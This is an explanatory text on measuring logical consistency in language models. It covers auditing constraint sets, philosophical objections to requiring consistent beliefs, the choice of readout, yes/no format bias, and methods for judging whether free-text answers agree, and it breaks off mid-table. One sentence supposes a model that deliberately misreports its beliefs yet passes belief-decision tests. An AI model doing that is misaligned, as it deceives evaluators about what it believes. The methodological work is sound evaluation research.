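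Hagström and colleagues found a related problem in the lists of permitted answers. For places of birth, the list includes both Glasgow and Scotland. Elazar and colleagues had written that a city and its country do not contradict each other, but the test counted only identical answers as consistent. LLaMA-65B, a 2023 model, gave matching answers 67% of the time on the 12 relations with overlapping answers and 74% on the other 18. The two groups may also differ in other ways.

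Awkward wording also lowered the scores. On the relations with clumsy patterns such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", LLaMA-65B's answers matched 77% of the time when both patterns were natural and 62% when one was clumsy. It's debatable whether this is a problem with the test. Keeping these items means partly measuring tolerance of bad English, but the constraint still holds because a reader understands both versions, and Hagström and colleagues argue that a model should cope with such small flaws.

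Constraints written by recent models have done well in some audits. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write questions related to existing forecasting questions, and had a model judge screen them. The judge rejected 1 of 1,581 negations and 25 of 1,587 chains, in which each event implies the next. It rejected 35 of 404 partitions, which are harder to write because their outcomes must cover every possibility without overlapping. Yuan and colleagues then reviewed 50 approved groups of each type themselves and found no errors.

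This is a good result, but it doesn't rule out errors among the approved groups. If 5.82% of them were wrong, a random sample of 50 would still contain no errors 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.0582)⁵⁰ = 0.05. Yuan and colleagues therefore give 5.82% as the upper limit on the error rate for each type. In the example above, an error rate of only 5% made 72% of the violations spurious. Pooling all 150 groups lowers the limit to 1.98%, but at that rate about half of the same model's violations could still be spurious.

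Other audits have been much less favorable. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested robot controllers on reworded instructions that a model judge and a text-similarity filter had approved. A single author who knew the hypotheses relabeled 240 of the rewordings and judged that 78 (32%) changed the task. The standard was strict. A rewording passed only if a robot that did exactly what the original asked would also have done exactly what the rewording asked. On tasks where the instruction determines what the robot should do, the controller OpenVLA lost 55.8 points on the rewordings that changed the task and 31.8 on those that didn't, so some of its apparent fragility came from following a different instruction. The overall results changed little when the rewordings that changed the task were left out.

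Rules that software collects in bulk are also risky, because nobody reads most of them. *Enriching Large-Scale Eventuality Knowledge Graph with Entailment Relations* (2020) built about 100 million implications between events automatically, and crowd workers judged about 90% of a sample correct. That accuracy may be good enough for a search engine, but in a consistency test the incorrect implications would put a good model in the bottom row of the table above.

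### Relabeling a set of implications

Human labels need checking as well. *Probabilistic Models of Relational Implication* (Holt, 2019) examined a dataset in which crowd workers had decided whether one relation implies another, for instance whether "tutors at" implies "works for". Holt gave three university-educated native English speakers 150 rules that the workers had accepted, showing them each pair of relations in random order.

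| Experts' verdict | Rules |
|---|---|
| Holds only in the stated direction | 42 |
| Holds in both directions | 37 |
| Holds only in the opposite direction | 49 |
| No implication | 22 |

The experts agreed with 79 of the 150 labels, or 53%. Some errors were glaring, such as a rule that a person who never wrote a symphony composed one. Most, however, were reversals, in which the workers had noticed that the two relations were connected but got the direction wrong.

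Holt designed a new labeling scheme to avoid that mistake. Workers saw both directions of a rule one after the other, in plain sentences of the form "If you know that ..., can you tell that ...?" They had to score over 90% on a page of 15 test questions before starting, and every later page contained another test question. At least four workers judged each item. Relabeling 3,148 rules this way cost $201.

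Experts then agreed with 285 of 300 new judgments, or 95%. This is a share of single directions, two for each rule, so it isn't directly comparable to the earlier percentage, which was a share of rules. The 15 disagreements must have affected between 8 and 15 of the 150 rules, so between 90% and 95% of the rules were right in both directions, which is still a very large improvement.

A rule can be correctly labeled as an implication and still have exceptions, which may make it unsuitable for a consistency test. Holt treats implication as a matter of degree, because someone who tutors at a university might only be using its rooms. Labels also depend heavily on how implication is defined. In *Experiments with Three Approaches to Recognizing Lexical Entailment*, Turney and Mohammad (2014) labeled the same word pairs under two definitions of entailment, a stricter one based on whether one word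 can replace the other in a sentence and a looser one based on how the words are related. Turney marked 22% of pairs as entailing under the stricter definition and 51% under the looser one. A tester should therefore decide what "implies" means before asking anyone to check the rules.

### Can it be reasonable to hold inconsistent beliefs?

Some philosophers would object to consistency tests even if every constraint were true. In the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, an author has researched every statement in a book and believes each one. The author also knows that nearly all long books contain mistakes, and says in the preface that this one must too. The author's beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems reasonable. If the book makes 300 independent statements and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the preface is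 about 95% likely to be right.

Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox (1961) has the same structure. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so it seems reasonable to believe of each one that it will lose. But one ticket is certain to win.

In both paradoxes, the dispute is over whether it is irrational to hold an inconsistent set of beliefs, not over whether the set contains a false one. The author can't tell which statement is false, and giving up 300 well-supported beliefs to get rid of a few errors would be worse than keeping the errors.

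Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson propose a weaker requirement in *Accuracy, Coherence, and Evidence* (2015). An agent fails it if changing its answers about which statements to accept or reject, taken all together, could give fewer mistakes in at least one possible situation and no more in any other. For example, an agent fails if it answers yes to both "Is it a bird?" and "Is it a fish?" about the same animal. It makes one mistake if the animal is a bird or a fish, and two if it is a spider. Answering no to both would also make one mistake for a bird or a fish, but none for a spider.

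The book's author meets the requirement. Easwaran and Fitelson prove that an agent meets it whenever some assignment of probabilities puts everything the agent accepts above 1/2 and everything it rejects below 1/2, and the 300 statements and the preface are all well above 1/2. Surprisingly, the requirement also allows an agent to accept both a statement and its exact negation. That agent makes exactly one mistake whatever the truth is. An agent that rejects both also makes exactly one, and an agent that accepts only one of them makes either none or two, so no other pair of answers is sure to do at least as well and sometimes better. The probability condition rules out accepting both, because a statement and its negation can't both be more likely than not.

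Defenders of full consistency usually deny that a high probability is enough for belief. Dana Nelkin, in *The Lottery Paradox, Knowledge, and Rationality* (2000), argues that statistical grounds alone don't make it rational to believe that a ticket will lose. The holder should believe only that it will very probably lose, which is compatible with some ticket winning. This works less well for the preface, since the author has real evidence for every statement in the book. Hannes Leitgeb, in *The Stability of Belief* (2017), offers a more general answer. Roughly, he holds that a rational agent believes a claim only if the claim's probability would stay high whatever the agent learned, provided it was compatible with the agent's beliefs. Such beliefs are always consistent, but they depend on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities. Someone only wondering whether ticket 7 will win may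 believe that it won't, but someone considering all 1,000 tickets separately may not.

Mark Kaplan, in *Decision Theory as Philosophy* (1996), defends consistency by its role in argument. People criticize a position by showing that it leads to a contradiction, and if inconsistent beliefs were acceptable, it is hard to see why that should trouble anyone. This is a serious point, but it seems to apply mainly to short arguments. The chance that at least one of several beliefs is false is never more than the sum of their separate chances of being false. If the beliefs can't all be true, that sum must be at least 1. So n beliefs that are each at least t probable can conflict only if

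n × (1 − t) ≥ 1.

If an agent believes only what it considers at least 90% likely, it takes at least ten beliefs to produce a conflict. At 99%, it takes at least 100. Two beliefs can conflict only if at least one of them is no more than 50% likely.

The objection therefore applies to tests that require a large set of yes-or-no answers to be true together, when the conflict appears only after combining many of them. A model that failed such a test could be in the same position as the author. The objection does not apply to tests on pairs of answers, such as negation and mutual exclusion. It hardly applies to transitivity tests, which use three answers, because at least one of three conflicting beliefs must be at most two-thirds likely. It also does not apply to tests of probabilities, since an author who gives each statement 99% and the preface 95% breaks no rule of probability.

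### Auditing a constraint set

1. **Check a random sample of each relation type before running the test.** At least two people should label the sample independently, using a written definition, and should judge both directions of every implication. This catches gross problems, but it is a slow way to prove that a set is clean. To show that fewer than 0.2% of the constraints are false, a reviewer would have to check about 1,500 without finding an error.

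2. **Review the violations.** This is much cheaper. In the example with 5% false constraints, a set of 1,000 constraints produces 69 violations, and a person who reads all 69 will find the 50 that are the test's fault. Reviewers should judge the constraint before they see the model's answers. They should pool the violations of every model in the comparison and remove a false constraint for all of them, or a model that passed through ignorance will keep the credit. Reviews can also turn up faults in the scoring. When *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* went through its reported failures, it found that a program for counting sentences had treated periods inside computer code as sentence endings, so that five sentences became eight.

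3. **Separate soft rules from strict ones.** A rule with exceptions can stay in the test if it has its own weight, based on how often it holds, and its own line in the results. *Language Models with Rationality* (2023) did something similar with multiple-choice questions. It strictly required at least one option to be true but only penalized choosing more than one, because some questions have several valid answers. Weights need care when rules overlap. In BeliefBank, a rat catches mice and has a tail, and several weak rules of this sort together overruled the model's correct answer that a rat is not a cat.

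4. **Ask the model whether it accepts the rule.** *Language Models with Rationality* did this for the implications in its belief graphs. If a model denies that every dog has a tail, it isn't contradicting itself when it describes a dog without one. If it agrees that every dog has a tail, then calls the boxer a dog and says the boxer has no tail, its three answers can't all be true, and this holds even though the rule is false. The question should say "every dog, without exception", since a yes to "Do dogs have tails?" leaves room for exceptions. Kassner and colleagues suggested asking models for the rules in this way, and warned that it could add noise. A tester should also report how many rules the model accepted, because a model that rejects them all can't break any.

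5. **Publish the violation rate before and after the review.** In the example, removing the 50 false constraints leaves 19 violations among 950 constraints, and the rate falls from 6.9% to 2%.

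## Choosing how to read out the model's answer

In Li, He and Li's tests, changing only the readout cut Qwen3.8-27B's average violation of the negation rule by more than half. Testers therefore need to know what each readout records and what it can miss.

### Seven readouts

Suppose a tester wants to know how a model answers "Is a swallow a fish?"

To read the first-token probability, the tester gives the model the question and looks at the probabilities of each possible first token of its answer. The tester adds up the probabilities of the tokens that mean yes, does the same for no, and divides the yes total by the sum of the two. One run gives a graded answer without sampling noise, but it requires access to token probabilities, which some companies don't provide. It also misses what the model would have written after a different opening, such as "That depends". If yes and no together have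 a probability of only 5%, the result reflects only that 5%. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, a study of how models learn from coin tosses, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) interpret a readout only where the permitted answers have a combined probability of at least 0.3.

The tester can list lettered options in the prompt ("A. Yes", "B. No"), let the model reply, and use a program to extract the letter from the reply. This records what a user would see. However, models can favor a particular letter or position in the list, and the program can extract the wrong letter.

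In a free-text test, the tester asks the model for a sentence, and a person or another model judges which side the sentence takes. This avoids any bias toward particular answer options, because none are listed. However, judging takes more work and introduces its own errors, and some sentences don't take a side.

A stated probability or rating shows how strongly the model favors an answer. A simple way to get such a number, used in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), is to give the model the evidence and the event in a separate conversation, leave out any actions or payoffs, ask five times and average the replies. The numbers may still be uninformative. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models stated nearly maximal confidence whether they were right or wrong. Token probabilities are not clearly better or worse than stated confidence.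 According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which looks better can depend on how the researcher compares them, even when the answers are the same.

A tester can also let the model reason in writing before it answers in any of these formats. The reasoning may change the answer as well as reveal it. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

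Choices in a task are another kind of evidence. The tester sets up a situation, such as a bet or a medical diagnosis, in which the best action depends on the fact in question, and records what the model does. This shows what guides its behavior, but a choice depends on goals as well as beliefs. A model that turns down a favorable bet may doubt the claim or just be cautious.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The tester collects activations for many statements known to be true or false, trains the probe to tell the true ones from the false ones, and applies it to new statements. This requires access to the model's internals. The training labels also bring in outside information, and *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes it harder to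 treat the result as the model's own belief. A probe can also find information that the model never uses.

### First tokens and written answers

First-token probabilities became a common way to score multiple-choice tests. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared them with the written answers of six chat models. They took 414 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys, asked each one ten times with the options in different orders, and trained a classifier to sort the written replies. The two readouts disagreed on 66.2% of answers for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest.

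Refusals caused part of the disagreement, and the prompt's format also contributed. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer C, the first-token readout for the largest Llama 2 model was C about 85% of the time, while the model's written answers were more evenly spread.

When the order of the options changed, written answers were more stable than first-token answers in five of the six models, although the difference was tiny in one of the five. Refusals may explain some of this stability, since a model that always refuses gives the same answer every time.

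The readout can still go wrong with newer models. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, studied training that makes models ignore misleading hints. Their first readout for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct counted two tokens for each letter, such as "B" with and without a space in front. But Llama often begins its answer with "(B)", and the readout ignored the single token for "(B". As a result, the readout disagreed with the written answer on 6.9% of test prompts for the original model, 11.6% after one type of training and 19.7% after another. It also made one type of training appear to increase the influence of unfamiliar hints when it had not.

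Adding the missing tokens did not completely solve the problem. If a model assigns 0.30 to "B", 0.25 to "(B" and 0.35 to "C", the total for B is 0.55, but a model that always writes the most probable token will write C. Gupta and colleagues switched to the most probable form of each letter and required the readout to match the written answer on at least 97% of test prompts. All 24 versions of Llama then matched on at least 99%.

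Extracting the written answer also caused errors. When a prompt contained several sample questions, the models often answered all of them in turn, and the program recorded the answer to the first sample instead of to the real question.

### Separating the verdict from the answer format

Even when a "yes" is recorded correctly, the reason for it can be unclear. A model that says yes to "Do you approve? Answer yes or no" has endorsed the action, used the word "yes" and chosen the option printed first. If it also says yes to "Do you oppose?", any of these three could explain it. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, designed an experiment to separate the three explanations.

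The experiment used 20 moral dilemmas. Each offered one course of action that does harm or breaks a rule for the greater good, and another that follows the rule. The experiment tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations (combinations of a model and a reasoning setting), using 1.35 million separate calls in total. The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because two about veterinary medicine triggered refusals from some models.

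Huang asked about each decision in pairs of questions that reversed one feature of the answer format. For the words "yes" and "no", let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the greater-good course when this means saying yes, and p₋ the probability that it endorses the same course when this means saying no. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

The model's stance is z, which runs from −1 (always against the course) to 1 (always for it). The effect of the format is b, which is positive if the model favors "yes" and negative if it favors "no". Suppose a model says yes to "Do you approve?" 50% of the time and no to "Do you oppose?" 90% of the time. Then z = 0.5 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.4 and b = 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so the model leans towards both supporting the course and saying no.

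A negation test also measures b. The probabilities of saying yes to the two questions add up to p₊ + (1 − p₋) = 1 + b, so b is the amount by which they violate the complement rule. A negation test alone can't show whether the violation comes from the word, its position or something else.

Huang also reversed the printed order to "no or yes" to separate the model's preference for a word from its preference for a position. Reversing the order flips the sign of the position preference but leaves the word preference unchanged. If b₁ is the pull with "yes" printed first and b₂ is the pull with "no" first, the word effect is (b₁ + b₂)/2 and the position effect is (b₁ − b₂)/2.

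However, "yes" always gives an affirmative answer, so a model that seems to favour the word may really favour answering affirmatively. Huang therefore replaced the words with letters, as in "A for yes or B for no". The verb, the meaning of the letters and their order each have two options, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. Comparing them isolates any tendency to answer affirmatively regardless of the verb, letter or position.

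The results for two models without reasoning show why this matters.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent bias (b₁) | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Part due to the word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Part due to position | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Attachment to the affirmative verdict | +0.04 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to almost everything. Its probabilities of approving and opposing the same course added up to only about 0.09 on average. It favored the word "no" and the option printed last, so the two effects reinforced each other when "no" came last. When "no" came first, they worked against each other, and the bias shrank to roughly −0.5. Some planned comparisons for this model lacked usable replies, so the exact figures are less certain.

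Luna would pass an ordinary test with reversed questions. But in the letter versions, it tended to answer affirmatively both when asked whether it approved and when asked whether it opposed. In the yes/no versions, a bias towards the affirmative verdict and a bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled out.

The attachment also appeared with other labels, such as 1 and 2. But when Huang reworded the whole question instead of changing one verb, it shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the +0.42 may therefore come from treating "approve" and "oppose" as exact opposites.

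Format has the largest effect when a model is undecided. Huang describes this with the formula

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the model's stance according to its ratings, m is the strength of the format's pull, and s is how gradually the answer changes with the stance. With m and s both at 0.2, an undecided model (θ = 0) has p₊ = 0.73 and p₋ = 0.27, so b is 0.46. At θ = 0.8 the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95, and b is only 0.04. A test of easy questions can therefore make a model look unaffected by format.

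Reasoning reduced some biases. Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22. Luna's apparent bias hardly changed, although its tendency toward the affirmative verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.22. Asking a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning on 99.1% of calls, so a tester should record how much reasoning took place.

The stance was measurable despite these effects. Huang had the models rate how acceptable each course was, using 24 combinations of scale, wording, direction and course. θ is the difference between the two courses' average ratings, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Estimates from different rating questions typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21, far less than the largest yes/no bias. The models also said in their own words what they would do, and committed to a course in 97.5% of these replies. A judge model recorded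 each choice, and a second judge almost always agreed with it. The median correlation between free text and ratings was 0.87, and free text agreed equally well with z. The readouts therefore rank the dilemmas in a similar order, but they may still differ in how strong a preference they show for one course.

### Yes and no in six languages

In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) asked eight models about up to 105 short moral stories in six languages. They read each reply twice, once from the opening "yes" or "no" and once from the whole sentence. After a plain question, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?", the two readings differed for 3.3% of replies. After a negative question, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", they differed for 31.3%.

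The models' judgments had hardly changed. Across stories, the sentences that followed negative questions had a median correlation of 0.94 with sentences from replies that did not have to open with yes or no. But the meaning of "yes" had changed. In reply to "Do you not agree?", yes can mean "I agree" or "I do not agree". Japanese speakers often use their word for yes in the second sense. Within English, the models used the first sense in 22% of replies to questions like "Do you not agree?" but 99% of replies to "Don't you think?"

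For a negation test, "Isn't a swallow a bird?" is a poor question if the tester records only the first word of the answer. A safer version gives two full statements, "A swallow is a bird" and "A swallow is not a bird", and asks for the letter of the true one. Huang and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.92 between this kind of letter answer and free sentences when both followed plain questions. Letter answers also took a clear side more often, 99% of the time compared with 85% for free sentences. Since models often favor the second option or the wording used in the question, the tester should vary the order of the options and the wording of the question.

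### Stated beliefs and decisions

Yamin and colleagues tested whether models' stated probabilities explain their decisions. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a certain condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They used four diagnostic tasks with GPT-5 (at two reasoning settings), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout.

If the stated probability sums up what the model has inferred about a patient, the model's diagnosis should not help predict who is actually ill among patients given the same probability. Suppose the model gives a group of patients a 30% probability of illness but diagnoses mainly the ones who turn out to be ill. Its diagnoses must be using information that the 30% leaves out. Unlike most consistency tests, this one requires knowing who is actually ill.

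All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test to some degree. On average, adding the decision reduced the error in predicting illness by about 15% for Llama-4 Scout and by 5 to 6% for the others. A second test checked whether models became more likely to diagnose illness as their stated probability rose, and only one combination clearly failed. Passing both tests wouldn't prove that a model holds the belief it states, because a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass.

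Smolin and Wilder compared decisions that should all depend on the same probability. In one version, the model should act if the probability is above one third. In another, missing a real case is penalized twice as heavily as a false alarm. In a third, a bet wins two points or loses one. An agent maximizing its average score should act above one third in all three. Weaker models often bet only at a higher probability, but the strongest model examined, GPT-5.6 Terra, showed little sign of this. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined.

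Researchers have also compared models' decisions with beliefs decoded by probes. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a grid in which it had to collect a key to open a door. A probe for whether the model held the key was 100% accurate before the model reasoned and 89.5% accurate afterwards. Yet the model's moves fitted the decoded beliefs better after reasoning. The average value lost by not choosing the best move, given those beliefs, fell from 0.467 to 0.268. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway.

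This comparison depends on knowing what the model values, which Okcu and colleagues had to infer from its moves. Before the model reasoned, their estimate predicted only 29.2% of its new moves, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four directions. So some of the gap before reasoning may come from a poor estimate of the model's values.

### Model or instrument?

When two readouts disagree, the model may be inconsistent or the tester may have misread it. Li and colleagues showed models a record of 64 coin tosses, then either had them predict the next toss or asked how many heads to expect in the next 100. An ideal observer would use the same probability for both, so they argue that any disagreement means the model is inconsistent. For Llama-3.1-8B, each 10-percentage-point rise in the share of heads in the record raised the predicted probability of heads by 7.4 points but the stated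 estimate by only 0.2.

The wording of the question accounted for only part of such gaps. The three smaller models' stated estimates followed the record more closely when the question was about the next toss instead of the next 100.

The evidence that the measurement method is at fault is strongest when the model's output stays the same and only the way researchers read it changes. The missing "(B" token and the ambiguous "yes" created disagreements that disappeared once they read the replies correctly. Free text, ratings and balanced yes/no questions also produced similar stances on the moral dilemmas, even though single yes/no questions could be badly biased.

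A tester can often check whether an apparent inconsistency comes from the readout by reading the same reply in two ways. If the two readings differ, at least one is wrong, and the disagreement is not evidence that the model is inconsistent. If the model gives conflicting replies to two equivalent questions and the tester has read both correctly, the model is inconsistent in the sense used here, even if the cause is a tendency to answer no. That tendency is still worth reporting separately, because it is weak evidence about the model's knowledge and a change of format may remove it. A mismatch between a stated belief and a decision is harder to classify, because the decision may also reflect goals or a tolerance for risk that the tester hasn't accounted for.

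### Choosing a readout

The best choice depends mainly on how people or software will use the model's answers.

| What the tester wants to know | Main readout | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a chatbot gives people consistent answers | Free text, judged by the whole reply | Count the replies that take no side |
| Whether software can act on a model's yes or no | The format that the software uses | Reverse the wording and the order of the options |
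| Whether probabilities are coherent | Stated probabilities, averaged over several calls | Ask for the same quantity in another way |
| How an open model answers a very large set of questions | First-token probability | Require at least 97% agreement with written answers on a sample |
| Whether an agent acts on what it reports | Choices with known payoffs | Ask for the probability in a separate conversation |
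| Whether a model contains certain information | Probe | Test whether changing the activations changes the answer |

A tester should use the same readout for every answer in a constraint. Otherwise a difference in format can look like a conflict between beliefs.

One readout is enough when the score concerns a single product with a fixed format. A second is worth adding when the tester wants to compare models or make a general claim about a model's beliefs, because models differ in their answering habits. In Huang's experiment, an ordinary test with reversed questions would have ranked Sonnet 4.5 last and Luna near the top, without detecting Luna's tendency to choose the affirmative verdict. The second readout should have different weaknesses from the first. Free text and lettered statements make a good pair, while "yes or no" and "A for yes, B for no" share too many weaknesses.

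The second readout can cover just part of the test. The museum could ask its 400 negation pairs in free text, then repeat 100 of them with lettered statements in both orders. That is enough to reveal a large effect of format, but not a small one. If the model contradicts itself about swallows in both formats, the problem is probably in its answers about swallows. If it does so in only one format, someone should read the replies before counting the violation.

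## Deciding whether two free-text answers agree

Free text shows what a model would tell its users, but the tester has to compare two passages. Suppose a visitor asks the museum's chatbot where swallows go in winter, and it replies, "They migrate to Africa." Another visitor rewords the question and gets, "Swallows fly south to warmer countries." The answers share hardly any words and one is more specific, yet both can be true.

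If a question has only two sides, as in Huang's moral dilemmas, the tester can record which side each reply takes and compare the records. For open questions, the tester has to compare the answers themselves.

### From string matching to model judges

The method that needs the least computation is a normalized string match. A program converts both answers to lower case, removes punctuation and words such as "the", and counts the answers as agreeing if the remaining text is identical. This works well for numbers, option letters and names in a fixed form. But it treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, an example from Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar's *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). They marked answers to reading-comprehension questions against a key and measured 82% accuracy under a loose rule about shared words and 65% under exact matching.

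Embedding similarity takes a little more compute. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers (a vector), placing similar texts close together. The program then checks whether the cosine similarity of the two vectors is above a threshold. Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) counts two answers as having the same meaning if their similarity is above 0.75.

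Comparing answers by the similarity of their vectors can fail to detect a contradiction. "Profits rose 5%" and "Profits fell 5%" can't both be true of the same period, but their vectors are likely to be close because the sentences share a subject, a number and a structure. Similarity mostly reflects what a text is about, and contradictory answers to one question are about the same thing. A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a loosely worded paraphrase can score lower than a direct contradiction. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan et al., 2025) gives an example in which passages from two versions of a software manual tied at 0.92 in their similarity to a question but gave contradictory answers.

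Embeddings do carry some information about whether a sentence affirms or denies something. In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) searched workplace policies for clauses that contradict each other. For each clause, they had a language model write an imaginary clause that contradicted it, then ranked candidates by their similarity to both. In a local government's policies, the contradicting clause appeared in the top 20 for 88% of contradictions, up from 81% when they used the original clause alone. Similarity is therefore useful for choosing which pairs to compare. It cut more than 1.5 million possible pairs in that collection to about 31,000, and a different method then decided which of them conflicted.

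A natural language inference (NLI) model checks whether one answer entails or contradicts the other. One-word answers aren't statements, so Kuhn and colleagues put the question in front of each answer. Two answers count as meaning the same if each entails the other, and as conflicting if the model returns "contradiction". Each comparison took less time than generating one token with the model under test. The NLI model that Sami and colleagues tested almost always missed conflicts over who has authority, such as the one between "The supervisor has final approval of leave" and "The personnel office has final approval of leave".

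A model judge is usually the most expensive option. The tester gives it the question, both answers and a definition of agreement, and records the label it returns. *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) prompts its judge to consider, among other things, whether the sentences make opposing claims about the same subject and whether both could be true in the same context. The paper's best system combined this judge with an NLI model and still made errors in both directions. It flagged a sentence saying that summaries go out automatically "upon submission" as contradicting one that required approval "before submission", although the approval can come first. It also missed a plain contradiction between a sentence requiring all joint projects begun after April 10, 2024 to follow a framework and another exempting them from it.

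### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn and colleagues introduced a method for grouping many answers to one question by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) extended it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to detect made-up answers that change each time the model responds.

1. Sample several answers to the question, typically ten.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
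3. Compare each new answer with the first member of every existing group. If the two entail each other, add the new answer to that group. If it matches no group, start another.
4. Calculate the semantic entropy, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. If the token probabilities aren't available, use the share of answers in each group.

Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if we count these as three different answers. Grouping the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33, which better reflects how settled the model's answer is.

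The accuracy of the grouping depends on the accuracy of the entailment checks. Kuhn and colleagues labeled 300 samples from each of two datasets by hand and found the checks about 93% and 95% accurate. At a temperature of 1.5, accuracy fell to 61% because many answers were nonsense.

The order of the answers can also change the groups. Suppose a checker treats "October 1998" as equivalent to both "1998" and "1 October 1998", but doesn't treat those two as equivalent to each other. If "October 1998" comes first, all three answers join one group, but if "1998" comes first, "1 October 1998" ends up in its own group.

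The main difficulty for a consistency test is that two answers can differ in meaning without conflicting. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that said a television service launched "in 1998" and also "on 1 October 1998". The exact date entails the year but the year doesn't entail the date, so the two-way entailment test put the answers in separate groups and the model looked uncertain. A consistency test needs to establish whether both answers can be true, which two-way entailment doesn't show.

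Neutral pairs therefore need their own category. "Swallows eat insects" and "Swallows nest in barns" are both reasonable replies to "What can you tell me about swallows?", and neither entails nor contradicts the other. Counting such pairs as conflicts would penalize a model for varying its details, and counting them as agreement would reward it for changing the subject.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) labels each of 25 sampled answers as entailing a given claim, contradicting it or neutral towards it, then calculates the entropy over the three labels. The entropy alone doesn't show which labels the answers received. Fifteen entailing answers and ten neutral ones give 0.67, and so do fifteen entailing answers and ten contradicting ones. A tester interested in consistency should therefore report the share of answers with each label.

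Farquhar and colleagues also used a looser rule, where two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule groups the two launch dates together. It can also group answers that conflict, because the procedure compares new answers only with the first member of a group. "Born in France" and "born in Germany" both entail "born in Europe", so if "born in Europe" came first, both would join its group. Comparing every pair avoids this but takes more computation. The stricter two-way rule is still used, for example in the benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026).

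Long answers need to be split into claims before they are compared, because two paragraphs can agree on one point and conflict on another. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 divide 21 short biographies into 150 separate claims, and agreed with all of its divisions. They then generated questions that each claim would answer, asked the model those questions, and compared the new answers with the claim. Most errors came from questions that didn't target the claim well.

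### What recent comparisons found

Mantravadi and colleagues generated 50 legal-style documents for a fictional aerospace company and planted contradictions in them. They compared an NLI model, GPT-4o as a judge, and a combination that followed whichever of the two was more confident when they disagreed. Within single documents, the NLI model found 81.6% of the real contradictions (recall), and 37.3% of its flags were correct (precision).

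| Detector | Within one document (38 real in 100 pairs): found | False alarms | Across two documents (51 real in 306 pairs): found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 31 | 52 | 34 | 178 |
| GPT-4o judge | 29 | 10 | 45 | 96 |
| Combined | 34 | 4 | 39 | 20 |

These false-alarm counts are probably worse than a tester would see on ordinary pairs. Mantravadi and colleagues built the test from planted contradictions and every pair that at least one detector had flagged, so it contained few obviously harmless pairs. Both models are also old.

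Sami and colleagues used real policies and contracts, and added conflicting clauses they had written to the two sets of workplace policies. Their system first collects pairs of clauses that might conflict, then a judge reads each pair along with the five clauses on either side of each clause. They report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). Across three collections, the NLI models scored 0.330 to 0.611, and the best judge for each collection scored 0.840 to 0.921.

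Part of that gap comes from the surrounding text, which the NLI model didn't see.

| What judged the pairs | Local government policies (F1) | University policies (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 0.611 | 0.469 |
| Phi-4, clauses alone | 0.453 | 0.165 |
| Phi-4, with surrounding text | 0.747 | 0.674 |
| GPT-5.1, clauses alone | 0.771 | 0.705 |
| GPT-5.1, with surrounding text | 0.840 | 0.869 |

Without the surrounding text, the small model Phi-4 approved every suspicious pair and did worse than the NLI model, while GPT-5.1 did better. Adding the surrounding text cut GPT-5.1's false alarms on the local government policies from 29 to 5, mostly because many apparent contradictions turned out to be a general rule and its exception. It also cut correct detections from 81 to 76. Giving the judge search tools instead of the surrounding text lowered its best score on those policies from 0.840 to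 0.690.

Stuhlmann and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge whether answers to questions about software manuals matched a reference answer, and they scored the same 17,377 answers with an NLI model. To check GPT-5.4's judgments, they reviewed 306 of the answers by hand without knowing either model's verdict or which system had written each answer.

| GPT-5.4 | NLI model | Answers | Checked | GPT-5.4 wrong |
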